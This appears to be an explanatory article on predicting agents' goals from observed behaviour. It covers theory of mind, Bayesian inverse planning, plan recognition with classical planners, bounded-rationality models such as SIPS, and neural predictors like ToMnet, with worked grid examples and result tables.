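# Predicting agents' goals from their behaviour without explicit models of their minds

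## What does it mean to predict an agent without modelling its mind?

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a chess program. Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is an old problem in psychology, and robotics, game theory and artificial intelligence have their own versions of it. People usually solve it by assuming that the agent has certain desires and beliefs. Many machine predictors work without one or both of these assumptions, and some contain no description of the agent's mind at all.

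Suppose a doctor leaves her office in a hospital and walks east along the main corridor while an overhead camera records her position every second. The pharmacy, the laboratory, two wards and the street exit are ahead of her, and an observer, human or machine, has to predict which one she is heading for. The question makes sense because people indoors usually head for a goal, such as a door or an object to pick up. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Context-Aware Human Trajectory Prediction* (2022) starts from this premise.

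An observer might try to predict the doctor's next action, her goal or her strategy. Her next action might be turning left at the coming junction. Her goal is the outcome her actions aim at, here a place. Her strategy is a standing rule by which she chooses actions or goals, such as "see the sickest patient first". Knowing one of these is not enough to work out the others. All five destinations require the same steps east for the first twenty metres, so predicting those steps correctly doesn't reveal her goal. Knowing her goal doesn't determine her steps either, because real pedestrians take different routes between the same two points and pause on the way. For this reason, *Scenario Compliant Indoor Pedestrian Trajectory Reconstruction from Partial Observation* (2026) aims for a distribution of plausible paths, whereas an ordinary route planner would give one. The strategies "sickest first"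 and "nearest first" send the doctor to the same bed whenever the sickest patient is also the nearest, so an observer would have to watch another day's round to tell them apart.

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the field, define a model of an agent broadly enough to cover all of this. It is a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction of some property of interest, such as the agent's future actions, the class of behaviour it belongs to ("defensive", say) or its current goals and plans. Some predictors get to one property by way of another. For people at a street crossing with four possible destinations, *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* (2018) first computes how probable each destination is given the path so far, then how the walk would continue towards each, and adds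 up the continuations in those proportions:

p(future path | path so far) = Σ p(future path | goal) × p(goal | path so far), summed over the goals.

### What the agent can see

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of situations an agent was in and actions it took. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. The observer sees only the trajectory. If the doctor tosses a coin at the junction and her colleague always turns left, their records for a single morning may look the same.

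Researchers usually describe such agents in one of two mathematical settings. In the first, a Markov decision process, the agent always knows the current state of the world but may be unsure what its actions will lead to. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines this process by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward function represents the agent's goal. If the doctor receives a large reward for reaching the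 laboratory and a small penalty for every step, her best policy is to go there by a short route.

A partially observable Markov decision process drops that last assumption. The agent now receives only an observation o, whose probability O(s′, a, o) depends on the action and the state it led to. To act well it has to remember, and it can do so by keeping a belief state b, a probability for every possible state of the world. After each action and observation it updates:

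b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b), summed over the old states s.

The formula adds up the probabilities of the ways of arriving in s′, weights the total by how well the new observation fits s′, and rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one.

Kaelbling and her co-authors give an example with four squares in a row. The third square from the west is the goal, and the other three look exactly alike. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and an agent at the end of the row stays put if it tries to go further. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal squares. It steps east and does not see the goal, so its probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it steps east again and still does not see the goal, they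 become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent now has good reason to think it is in the easternmost square and should turn back west. But if bad luck has left it in the second square, an onlooker who can see the whole row will see it walk away from its goal.

The observer can also lack information, independently of what the agent knows. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) studies goal recognition, the task of choosing an agent's goal from a list of candidates given part of its behaviour. The observer there has only a partial record of the agent's actions. In the same way, a camera recording the doctor may cover only half of the corridor, whether or not the doctor knows that the ward has moved upstairs.

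### Predicting by belief and desire

Psychologists call the everyday method using a theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody observes these states directly and because they can be used to predict behaviour. To test whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind, they showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person in a cage struggling to get bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24.

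Premack and Woodruff saw several ways to interpret that result. Sarah might be completing a sequence familiar from her own life. She might understand that the person wants the bananas, and pick what she would do in that situation. Or she might attribute to the person both a purpose and some knowledge of how to achieve it. They favoured this last interpretation, but admitted that the experiment could not show which one was correct.

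The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the everyday method into an explicit procedure, the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicting that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The alternatives are the physical stance, in which predictions are based on a thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, and the design stance, in which one assumes that the thing will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance doesn't require looking inside the thing. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines an intentional system as any system that one can predict and explain this way, "whatever its innards".

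Dennett acknowledges that the method cannot predict a stockbroker's exact trades or the exact words of a politician's speech. In chess it often cannot identify the next move, though it may narrow the legal moves to half a dozen worth considering. It does better at predicting less detailed outcomes, and does so with remarkably little effort. Dennett imagines a woman on the telephone to her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human eavesdropper immediately predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian with perfect knowledge of physics, who attributes no beliefs to people, can make the same prediction only by tracking an enormous number of particles. The example shows that prediction without attributing beliefs is possible in principle, but real observers who try it have far less information than the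 Martian.

### Three grades of observer

Machine predictors can be grouped in much the same way as the readings of Sarah's choices. A behaviour-only predictor has no variable designed to represent the agent's beliefs, desires or goals. It may still predict a destination, but only as the place where the trajectory will end. A goal-only predictor infers a goal and assumes that the agent knows the true state of the world. A belief-desire predictor has separate variables for the agent's beliefs and desires.

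In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built models that come close to all three and compared them with human judgements of the same animated scenes. In one scene, a student leaves his office to find lunch and can see a Korean food truck in the near parking spot. He walks past it and around the building, finds a Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

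The cue-based model, MotionHeuristic, uses ten fitted weights to convert the student's movement towards or away from each truck directly into ratings. The ratings are labelled as beliefs and desires because the task was to match people's answers, but the model computes them without representing a mind. A goal-only model, TrueBelief, treats the student as an agent in a Markov decision process who knows from the start what is behind the building, so the detour is wasted effort whichever truck he prefers. The full model, BToM, treats him as an agent in a partially observable process. There the detour makes sense, because he wanted something, had a false belief about where it was, looked, and settled for his second choice.

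By these grades, inverse planning only partly avoids modelling the mind, though it is commonly described as prediction without such a model. The method infers a goal by finding which goal would make a planning agent act as observed, usually using Bayes' rule to weigh the candidates. It can leave out beliefs, but it always includes an explicit goal, which is clearly a mental-state variable. TrueBelief, for example, leaves out the student's beliefs but still includes his desires.

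Neural networks raise the opposite difficulty, since they may learn to represent things their designers did not specify. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet on the trajectories of many artificial agents in small grid worlds. The network condenses an agent's past episodes into one list of numbers and the current episode into another, and uses both to predict the agent's next action, the objects it will pick up and the positions it will visit. The researchers call the second list a "mental state" embedding, but they did not specify what any number in it should stand for. They report that, after training on agents with a limited view of their world, the network had implicitly learned that such agents can hold false beliefs. Whether this amounts to representing a belief is disputed. In a further experiment, they trained the network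 to output the agents' beliefs as well, so that version no longer belongs to the behaviour-only grade.

So the grade describes how an observer is built, which its predictions alone may not reveal. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives the example of a man who opens a door for a colleague. He may have reasoned about what the colleague wants, or he may just always open doors, and no onlooker can tell which. The paper's example of successful habit-like prediction is Maia, a chess program trained on human games. Maia has no explicit theory of mind, yet in positions with several sensible moves it predicts the human player's choice about half the time. Dennett expected less specific predictions from the intentional stance. Chess is a favourable case, however, because both players see the whole board, so neither can be wrong about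 where the pieces are.

The case for modelling mental states explicitly rests largely on unfamiliar situations. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that predicting trajectories by pattern recognition cannot explain the reasoning behind the predictions, and that a theory of mind might better handle rare situations with little past data. He treats the second claim as an open question, because a theory of mind must also be learned, most obviously from observation.

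### How to score a prediction

The simplest way to score goal predictions is to count how often the top-ranked destination is where the person went. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) uses this measure for pedestrians filmed on a crowded street with five possible destinations, one of them a store. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but that is the right baseline only if the observer knows nothing about which destinations are popular. If 60% of the pedestrians went into the store, an observer who always guessed "store" would be right 60% of the time.

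Accuracy also depends on how much of the path the observer has seen, so researchers often report it at several points, such as after 10%, 30% and 50%. For a pedestrian, these percentages normally refer to the opening stretch of the walk, but in the benchmark that Gusmão et al. use, 30% means a random sample of the agent's actions, in order but with gaps. This sample can include the final action, which may reveal the goal.

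A first guess does not show how confident the observer was, so a second measure uses the probability the observer gave to what happened. Suppose two observers each watch ten people walk to one of two exits, and each names the right exit eight times. One gives its favourite a probability of 0.8 every time, the other 0.99. The usual score averages the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the exits people took, then converts the average back into a probability. The cautious observer scores 0.61 and the bold one 0.39. Their first-guess accuracy is the same, but the bold observer has done worse than someone who called every walk fifty-fifty, who would score 0.50. This score also has a ceiling when the walker's choice is random. If the walker tosses a fair coin at the junction, no observer can do better than 0.5 on that turn over the long run.

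The number of candidates matters most when a predictor may return several goals. Under the standard rule in goal recognition, an answer is correct if the true goal is anywhere in the returned set, so returning every candidate gives perfect accuracy. Gusmão and his co-authors therefore also report precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned. The table gives their results for two sets of problems with 10% of the actions visible. GPT-4o is an older OpenAI language model. The landmark method is a conventional program that counts how many of the steps essential to each goal have occurred. The "by chance" columns are simple calculations from the average numbers of candidates and returned goals.

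| Problems and predictor | Candidates | Goals returned | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance | Precision | Precision by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus, GPT-4o | 2.0 | 1.9 | 100% | about 95% | 53% | 50% |
| Blocks World, GPT-4o | 20.3 | 5.3 | 43.5% | about 26% | 14% | about 5% |
| Blocks World, landmark method | 20.3 | 1.3 | 44.3% | about 6% | 38% | about 5% |

GPT-4o's perfect score on Campus is very weak evidence of skill, because it nearly always returned both candidate goals. Its 43.5% on Blocks World is better evidence, even though the score is much lower. The landmark method has almost the same accuracy on Blocks World, but it returns only one or two goals where GPT-4o returns five.

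## How does inverse planning infer a goal from a path?

A doctor who walks past the pharmacy door is probably not going to the pharmacy. Inverse planning turns this kind of judgement into a calculation with three ingredients. A prior gives the probability of each goal before the agent moves. A planner, which is a program that works out how to reach a goal, gives the probability of each action if the agent had that goal. Bayes' rule combines the two. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this with vision. Computer graphics starts from a scene and produces an image, while vision works back from the image to the scene. In the same way, planning starts from a goal and produces actions, and the observer works back from the actions to the goal. In symbols:

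P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Π P(action | state, goal), multiplied over all the steps so far.

The sign ∝ means the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assumes each of the agent's choices depends only on its goal and current state, not on how it got there.

The planner also needs a rule for turning costs into probabilities. An observer who expected only perfect choices would rule out the true goal at the agent's first mistake. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann rule:

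P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the cheapest route to the goal that starts with that action).

The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost routes. When β is 1, each extra unit of cost divides an action's probability by about 2.7. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with an infinite β always chooses optimally (Lerner, 2024, *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*). Versions of the rule differ in what they count as the cost. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses the cost of the lowest-cost plan after the action, as above. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) uses the average cost for an agent that will keep making occasional mistakes.

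### An agent on an open grid

Suppose an agent starts at (0,0) on an open grid and can move one square north, south, east or west at a cost of 1. Its goal is either A, four squares east at (4,0), or B, four squares north at (0,4), and the observer considers both equally likely. The agent steps east.

If the goal is A, the shortest route that starts with a step east takes 4 steps. Routes that start with any other move take at least 6, because the agent has to make up for the wasted step. With β at 1, the rule gives east a probability of 1/(1 + 3e⁻²), or 0.71, and each of the other moves about 0.10. If the goal is B, north is the best first move, and east has a probability of about 0.10. After a step east, the probability of A is therefore 0.71/(0.71 + 0.10), or 0.88.

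The agent then steps east again. Under A this move has a probability of 0.71, as before. Under B its probability falls to 0.06, because north and west are both good moves from (1,0) and share most of the probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 0.506 for A and 0.006 for B, so the probability of A rises to 0.99.

| β | East, if the goal is A | East, if the goal is B | P(A) after one step | P(A) after two steps |
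|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The path is the same in every row, so the answers differ only because the observer assumes a more or less reliable agent. A single step east does not show which assumption is right. An observer who sets β too high will be overconfident, and will score badly on any measure that uses the probabilities and not just the first guess.

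The prior matters in the same way, but less as evidence accumulates. If nine out of ten agents on this grid go to B, then with β at 1, one step east raises the probability of A from 0.10 to only 0.45, and a second step raises it to 0.91.

### What the planner adds

The planner works from a map, so the same path can suggest different goals in different surroundings. Baker and colleagues showed sixteen people animated agents in a maze of 17 by 9 squares, with three marked goals and a wall in the way. When the wall was solid, going round it was the shortest route to both the upper and the lower goal on the far side, and people rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the agent still went round, people rated the lower goal less likely, as did the inverse planning model, because an agent heading there would have used the gap.

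Sometimes the agent went round the wall and then turned towards the lower goal. A model that allows only one fixed goal has to treat this turn as noise, and it matched people's ratings best with a low β of 0.5. A second model, which allowed the goal to change along the way, matched them best with a β of 2. Across all 99 animations, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.82 for the single-goal model's predictions and 0.97 for the changing-goal model's. These correlations don't measure how often either model named the goal correctly.

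A much cruder rule, that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. So on most paths, the planner added almost nothing to what the last move showed. It helped when the last move was ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. For example, after an agent had gone round a wall with a gap in it, people rated the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one, while the last-move rule made them about equally likely.

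The observer can also rerun a planner on a new map, which a table of learned habits doesn't allow. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe modelled an earlier experiment in which infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach an object. When the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, the infants looked longer at the old curved path than at a straight one, as if they had expected the circle to go straight. The model likewise gave the straight path a much higher probability, though its input had included only curved ones.

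### Comparing two plans

Working out the probability of every action in every state takes a lot of computation when the world is large. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) avoids this by using classical planners, general-purpose programs that search for an efficient sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. Earlier recognisers mostly compared the agent's actions with a handmade library of plans. Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a description of what each action requires and does. Their method keeps a goal if at least one of the most efficient plans for reaching it contains the observed actions in the right order.

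In one example, an agent rearranges six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick up T from the table. Spelling each word takes at least 14 actions from the starting arrangement. Only "tray" can still be spelled in 14 actions if the plan must include the ones observed, so the observer infers that "tray" is the goal.

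This test assumes a perfectly rational agent, and one wasted action can eliminate the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that fits the observations and the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

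P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

On the open grid, the shortest plan for A takes 4 steps if the first is east and 6 if it is not, so Δ is −2. For B, the lengths are 6 and 4, so Δ is +2. With β = 1, the probability of A is again 0.88. After two steps it is 0.98, slightly less than the 0.99 from the step-by-step calculation.

Comparing against plans that don't fit the observed path can separate goals that a comparison against the shortest plan can't. Suppose three goals lie to the upper left, directly above and to the upper right of an agent that can't move diagonally, and it steps up. The step is on a shortest route to all three, so comparing against the shortest plan wouldn't favour any of them. But only the goal directly above would have required a longer route if the agent had started sideways instead. The 2010 method therefore ranks that goal highest.

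The 2010 method also works when the agent wanders. In another example, an agent crosses an 11 by 11 grid with six possible goals and reaches the one called E. Its path is not a shortest path to any of them, so the 2009 test would have rejected all six. The 2010 method rates A, B and C most likely for the first three steps, C and D after seven steps, and E alone after eleven.

The method solves only two planning problems per goal, but each can be hard. In a version of the block puzzle with 20 candidate words and half of the actions visible, an optimal planner took 1,423 seconds on average. The true word was always among the top-ranked answers, although about two words tied for first place. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds and was right 54% of the time. A third planner, which kept improving its plans for up to 240 seconds, matched the optimal planner's results.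 In a cyberattack problem with 15 candidates, even the quick planner always included the true goal in its answers, and it took under six seconds. The agents in both problems had followed optimal plans, so these results don't show how well the method handles agents' mistakes.

Using only the best plan of each kind is also an approximation. If four plans for a goal tie for best and only one fits what the observer saw, the observations should have a probability of about a quarter. The method gives them a half, because it compares the plan that fits with just one of the three that don't. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still uses this shortcut, with the same pair of costs.

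### A list of goals or a reward function

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes goal recognition, which requires a list of candidate goals, from inverse reinforcement learning, which has no such list and looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be close to optimal. For the doctor in the corridor, goal recognition might return "laboratory, 0.9". Inverse reinforcement learning might return a value for each place she could visit, a penalty for climbing stairs and a smaller one for walking through a busy ward.

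A single goal is a special case of a reward function, with reward only at the goal. Reward functions can describe trade-offs that a list of destinations cannot, but there are far more of them, and many will fit the same path equally well. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe argue that the goals people attribute to one another are much more structured than the reward functions in conventional inverse reinforcement learning. These goals usually concern particular objects or other agents, and may include a preferred way of reaching them.

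Their own model can represent such goals. They showed sixteen people a mouse running to a piece of cheese from four starting points. In one condition the mouse always ran first to the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box. After one run, people still expected it to go straight to the cheese next time. With each further run they became more confident that it would go by way of the spot. The model explains this with a prior that favours simple goals and a likelihood that favours "the cheese, by way of that spot" more strongly with each run.

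Other researchers have extended the list of candidates. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, each candidate is a short computer program that can specify subgoals, their order and physical constraints. Some recent methods drop the planner. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) distinguishes recognisers that rely on plan libraries, those that rely on planning, and "model-free" ones that use learned policies or neural predictors instead of a description of the world.

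### Agents that plan a little and then act

All the methods so far assume that the agent could have found the best route, even if it doesn't always follow it. People often can't plan that far ahead. They plan a few steps, take them, and then plan again, and sometimes they get stuck. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built this limited planning into the observer's model of the agent.

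The simulated agent begins with a random search budget, the number of situations it will consider before it stops planning. It searches towards its goal with some randomness until the budget runs out, then follows a partial plan to a promising situation without searching further. When the plan ends or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and searches again. Its mistakes therefore come from short-sighted planning, not from slips in carrying out a good plan.

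The observer now has to consider what the agent might have been planning as well as what it wants:

In inverse planning, the probability of a goal given the observed actions is proportional to the goal's prior probability times the probability of those actions if the agent had that goal. The second term is a sum over all possible sequences of partial plans the agent could have followed. For each sequence, two probabilities are multiplied together at every step: the probability of the current plan given the previous plan, the state and the goal, and the probability of the observed action given the current plan and the state.

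There are too many sequences to add up, so the algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a sample of hypotheses, ten per goal in the main experiments. Each hypothesis consists of a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the algorithm extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the move. A fuller version periodically replaces poor hypotheses with copies of good ones, and can bring back a discarded goal if the agent starts to approach it. Since the algorithm plans ahead only when a plan runs out of steps, it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

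SIPS can infer a goal from a failed attempt. In a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems, an agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. It picks up the nearest key and uses it on the first door, when it should have collected two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. A recogniser that compares complete plans can't infer this goal, because no plan that begins with these actions reaches the blue gem. SIPS can't yet identify the goal when the agent takes the key, but it rules out the red gem when the agent walks past that gem's door, and infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent uses its key on the first door to it.

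Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a Boltzmann policy for each goal by repeatedly estimating the value of sampled states. They also ran a version that was given in advance the states the agent would visit, which no real observer could know. The table shows how often the top-ranked goal was correct halfway through the agent's path and the average computing time per step.

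| Problem (candidate goals) | SIPS | Inverse reinforcement learning | With advance knowledge of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 56%, 2.6 s | 42%, 0.2 s | 44%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 60%, 7 s |
| Block words (5) | 84%, 4.2 s | 49%, 64 s | 80%, 2 s |
| Cyberattack (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

SIPS scores higher than the ordinary baseline on every problem at this point, but two of the baseline's scores, 33% and 5%, are the same as guessing. The baseline's computation had not converged in those worlds, so the comparison shows that SIPS is practical there but not that its model of the agent is better. The baseline with advance knowledge is a fairer test of the model. SIPS leads it on three problems halfway through but trails it on all four by three-quarters of the way.

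The imperfect agents in these tests also came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes. In separate tests, five people acted as the agents and contributed 30 trajectories each. Three quarters of the way through, SIPS named the right goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in the block puzzle, compared with 73% and 87% for agents that matched its assumptions. The evidence on failed and roundabout plans comes from a pilot study in which eight people judged ten trajectories. SIPS's probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, and the advance-knowledge baseline's at 0.51. The baseline did badly partly because it assumes a Boltzmann agent, which may accidentally undo its last move at any time, so when an agent turned back to fetch a second key, the baseline still gave the highest probability to the gem the agent had been walking towards.

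### Goals made up of smaller tasks

People often describe what someone is doing at several levels. A cook picks up an onion to chop it, chops it to make soup, and makes soup as part of a three-course dinner. Planning researchers represent these levels with a hierarchical task network, which gives one or more ways to break each large task into smaller ones, down to single actions. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) combines these networks with Bayesian inference. The only earlier planning-based recogniser for such networks gave no probabilities.

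Their model describes how a goal leads to observations in three stages. The agent breaks its goal down into actions, choosing among recipes by the Boltzmann rule. It then puts the actions into a workable order, with every available action equally likely to come next. Finally, the observer sees some or all of the actions completed so far. The method estimates how well a goal explains the observations by dividing the probability of a plan that fits them by the probability of an unrestricted plan for the same goal, much as Ramírez and Geffner compare two costs.

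The main test was a kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main courses and 5 desserts, which combine into more than a thousand possible meals. These are too many to evaluate one by one, so the planner generates up to five candidates and the method ranks them. The results below are for an observer who sees every action up to a given point.

| Share of the plan seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
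| First guess correct, three-stage model | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Answer correct, earlier recogniser | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| True meal among the five candidates | 22.3% | 72.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

The three-stage model is better early in the meal and worse later. Its early errors come mostly from the shortlist, which usually does not contain the true meal. Later the true meal is nearly always on the shortlist, and the errors come from the ranking. One possible reason is that the model treats the lowest-cost plan returned by the planner as the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues point out that these can differ, for example when the lowest-cost plan involves choosing among many alternative recipes and each choice lowers the plan's probability.

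The probabilistic model can in principle also handle actions unrelated to the goal. If the cook picks up a plate halfway through making soup, and no soup recipe uses a plate, the model lowers the probability of soup, whereas the earlier recogniser rules it out. This requires a planner that can insert unrelated actions into a plan, and the few that exist work only under restrictions.

### Adding beliefs

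So far the agent has known where everything is. Now suppose that there is coffee at A and tea at B on the open grid, but the agent may think they are swapped. It steps east. If the observer assumes that the agent knows the truth, the probability that it wants coffee is 0.88, as before. If the observer thinks the agent is just as likely to be wrong as right, the observer learns nothing from the step about which drink it wants. "Wants coffee and thinks it is at A" and "wants tea and thinks it is at A" each have a probability of 0.44, and the probability that the agent wants coffee stays at 0.50. If the observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is right, that probability is 0.80.

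The calculation has the same form as before, with a belief added alongside the goal. Leaving out the observer's own uncertainty about the state of the world, the version that Ying and his colleagues use amounts to

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(first belief) × Π P(action | current belief, goal) × P(next belief | what the agent sees).

This is the core of Bayesian theory of mind, the approach behind the belief-desire model in the food-truck study. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) replaces the Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the state, with a partially observable one. The planner now has to predict what an agent would do given what it believes, including when it would go and look for more information. The observer also needs a prior over the agent's beliefs, which the path alone cannot supply, as the coffee example shows.

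An observer can allow for an agent's uncertainty without inferring its beliefs from scratch. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner extend their approach to agents that see only part of the world and whose actions may fail. But their observer shares the agent's whole model of the situation except the goal.

Inferring both a goal and a belief takes a lot of computation. If five objects could each be in any of ten places, there are 100,000 possible arrangements, and a belief assigns a probability to each one. The observer would have to run the planner for every combination of a goal and a candidate belief, and planning under uncertainty is already much harder than planning without it. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) reduces the computation by storing a separate set of probabilities for each object's location, which takes only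 50 numbers in this example. However, such a belief can't represent connections between locations, such as "the cup is wherever the plate is".

An observer who knows that the agent is well informed can use the same inference to learn about the world. Ying and his colleagues tested this with a treasure hunt in which players had to find which of several wizards held an amulet. They could search for themselves or, at a smaller cost, watch another player who already knew. In one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average, until the other player turned and revealed which wizard had the amulet. When the researchers added two more wizards, which made the early steps ambiguous, people watched for 7.0 steps. A model that inferred the other player's goal and weighed the cost of watching stopped at almost the same points. Across all the maps, its predictions of how long people would watch correlated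 at 0.83 with how long they did.

### What if the agent isn't rational?

Real agents have habits, repeat their mistakes and sometimes don't plan at all. Baker's thesis argues that the theory doesn't require people to be rational, only that observers expect them to be roughly rational and explain their behaviour by finding the beliefs and desires that make it look most sensible. This is a good defence of inverse planning as an account of human observers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know where the agent is going.

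Inverse planning has limits even as an account of how human observers infer goals. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) asked 47 people to guess which item an agent was building from the parts it had collected. Full inverse planning, which considers every possible plan, had a correlation of 0.77 with their answers, compared with 0.92 for a model that favours plans that are easy to predict. The full model tended to fit worse when more kinds of part were still to be collected, which left more plans possible. Nakahashi and Yamada chose tasks on which the two models disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary situations.

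For predicting the agent itself, the standard reply that β already allows for mistakes holds only if the mistakes are random. Suppose the agent on the open grid wants to reach B but always goes two squares east first, to avoid a puddle that isn't on the observer's map. With β at 1, the observer is 99% sure of A by the time the agent turns north. That falls to 95% after one step north, 72% after two and 26% after three. A lower β would make the observer less confident in the wrong answer, but also slower to recognise agents that take the direct route. Lerner proposes letting β vary from state to state, so that an agent can be skilled in some situations and clumsy in others. The idea has had only a preliminary test on simulated agents.

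The observer could also infer a more complex goal, such as reaching B by way of (2,0), as people did with the mouse and the cheese. After several such walks, this goal would predict the next one well. But Lerner notes that, under the Boltzmann rule, every pattern of behaviour has some cost function that reproduces it, so an observer who is free to invent goals could explain anything. The observer therefore needs a prior that gives odd goals low probability, and a single detour will rarely be enough to overcome it.

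SIPS gives a more specific answer by attributing errors to limited planning instead of random slips. Its results with human agents suggest that this is a reasonable approximation in small puzzles. But it still depends on guessing roughly how the agent searches. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated block-puzzle agents that judged their progress by a much cruder measure than SIPS assumed, accuracy at the three-quarter mark fell from 87% to 43%. They attribute part of the drop to the agents' highly random behaviour, which would be hard for any observer to interpret.

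None of these replies covers a rational agent that knows someone is watching. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a program for animators that chooses a character's actions for their effect on what an inverse planner infers. In one study, viewers were nine times likelier to identify the relationship between two characters correctly when this program chose the movements than when an ordinary planner did. The program can also mislead the observer. To create a plot twist, it produced a robot that pushes a living cube of cheese towards the tile the cheese seems to want, so the observer infers that the robot wants to help. Halfway through, the robot keeps pushing and traps the cheese against a wall.

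## How does a neural network learn to predict an agent's goal?

Inverse planning requires someone to write a planner and decide what the agent tries to minimise, how reliable it is and how far ahead it looks. A learned sequence model replaces most of these decisions with examples. It is a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer feeds the network part of a recorded trajectory, compares its prediction with what the agent did next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights reflect how the recorded agents tend to behave, although nobody has programmed in the idea that agents plan or want anything.

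Several later systems build on ToMnet, the network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained on agents in small grid worlds.

### Inside ToMnet

ToMnet consists of three smaller networks trained together. Suppose an agent has walked through four mazes and is partway through a fifth.

1. The character network turns each of the four past episodes into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total is the agent's character vector.
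2. The "mental state" network reads the current episode up to the previous step, along with the character vector, and produces a second set of numbers.
3. The prediction network takes both results and the current state of the maze. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the agent will consume each object by the end of the episode, and a map of the squares it will probably visit, in which earlier visits count for more.

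An agent consumes an object by walking onto it, which usually ends the episode. ToMnet's second output predicts how the trajectory will end, so for an agent that wants one particular object, it also predicts the agent's goal. The network receives the whole maze, including parts the agent can't see, but never the agent's reward function, policy or name.

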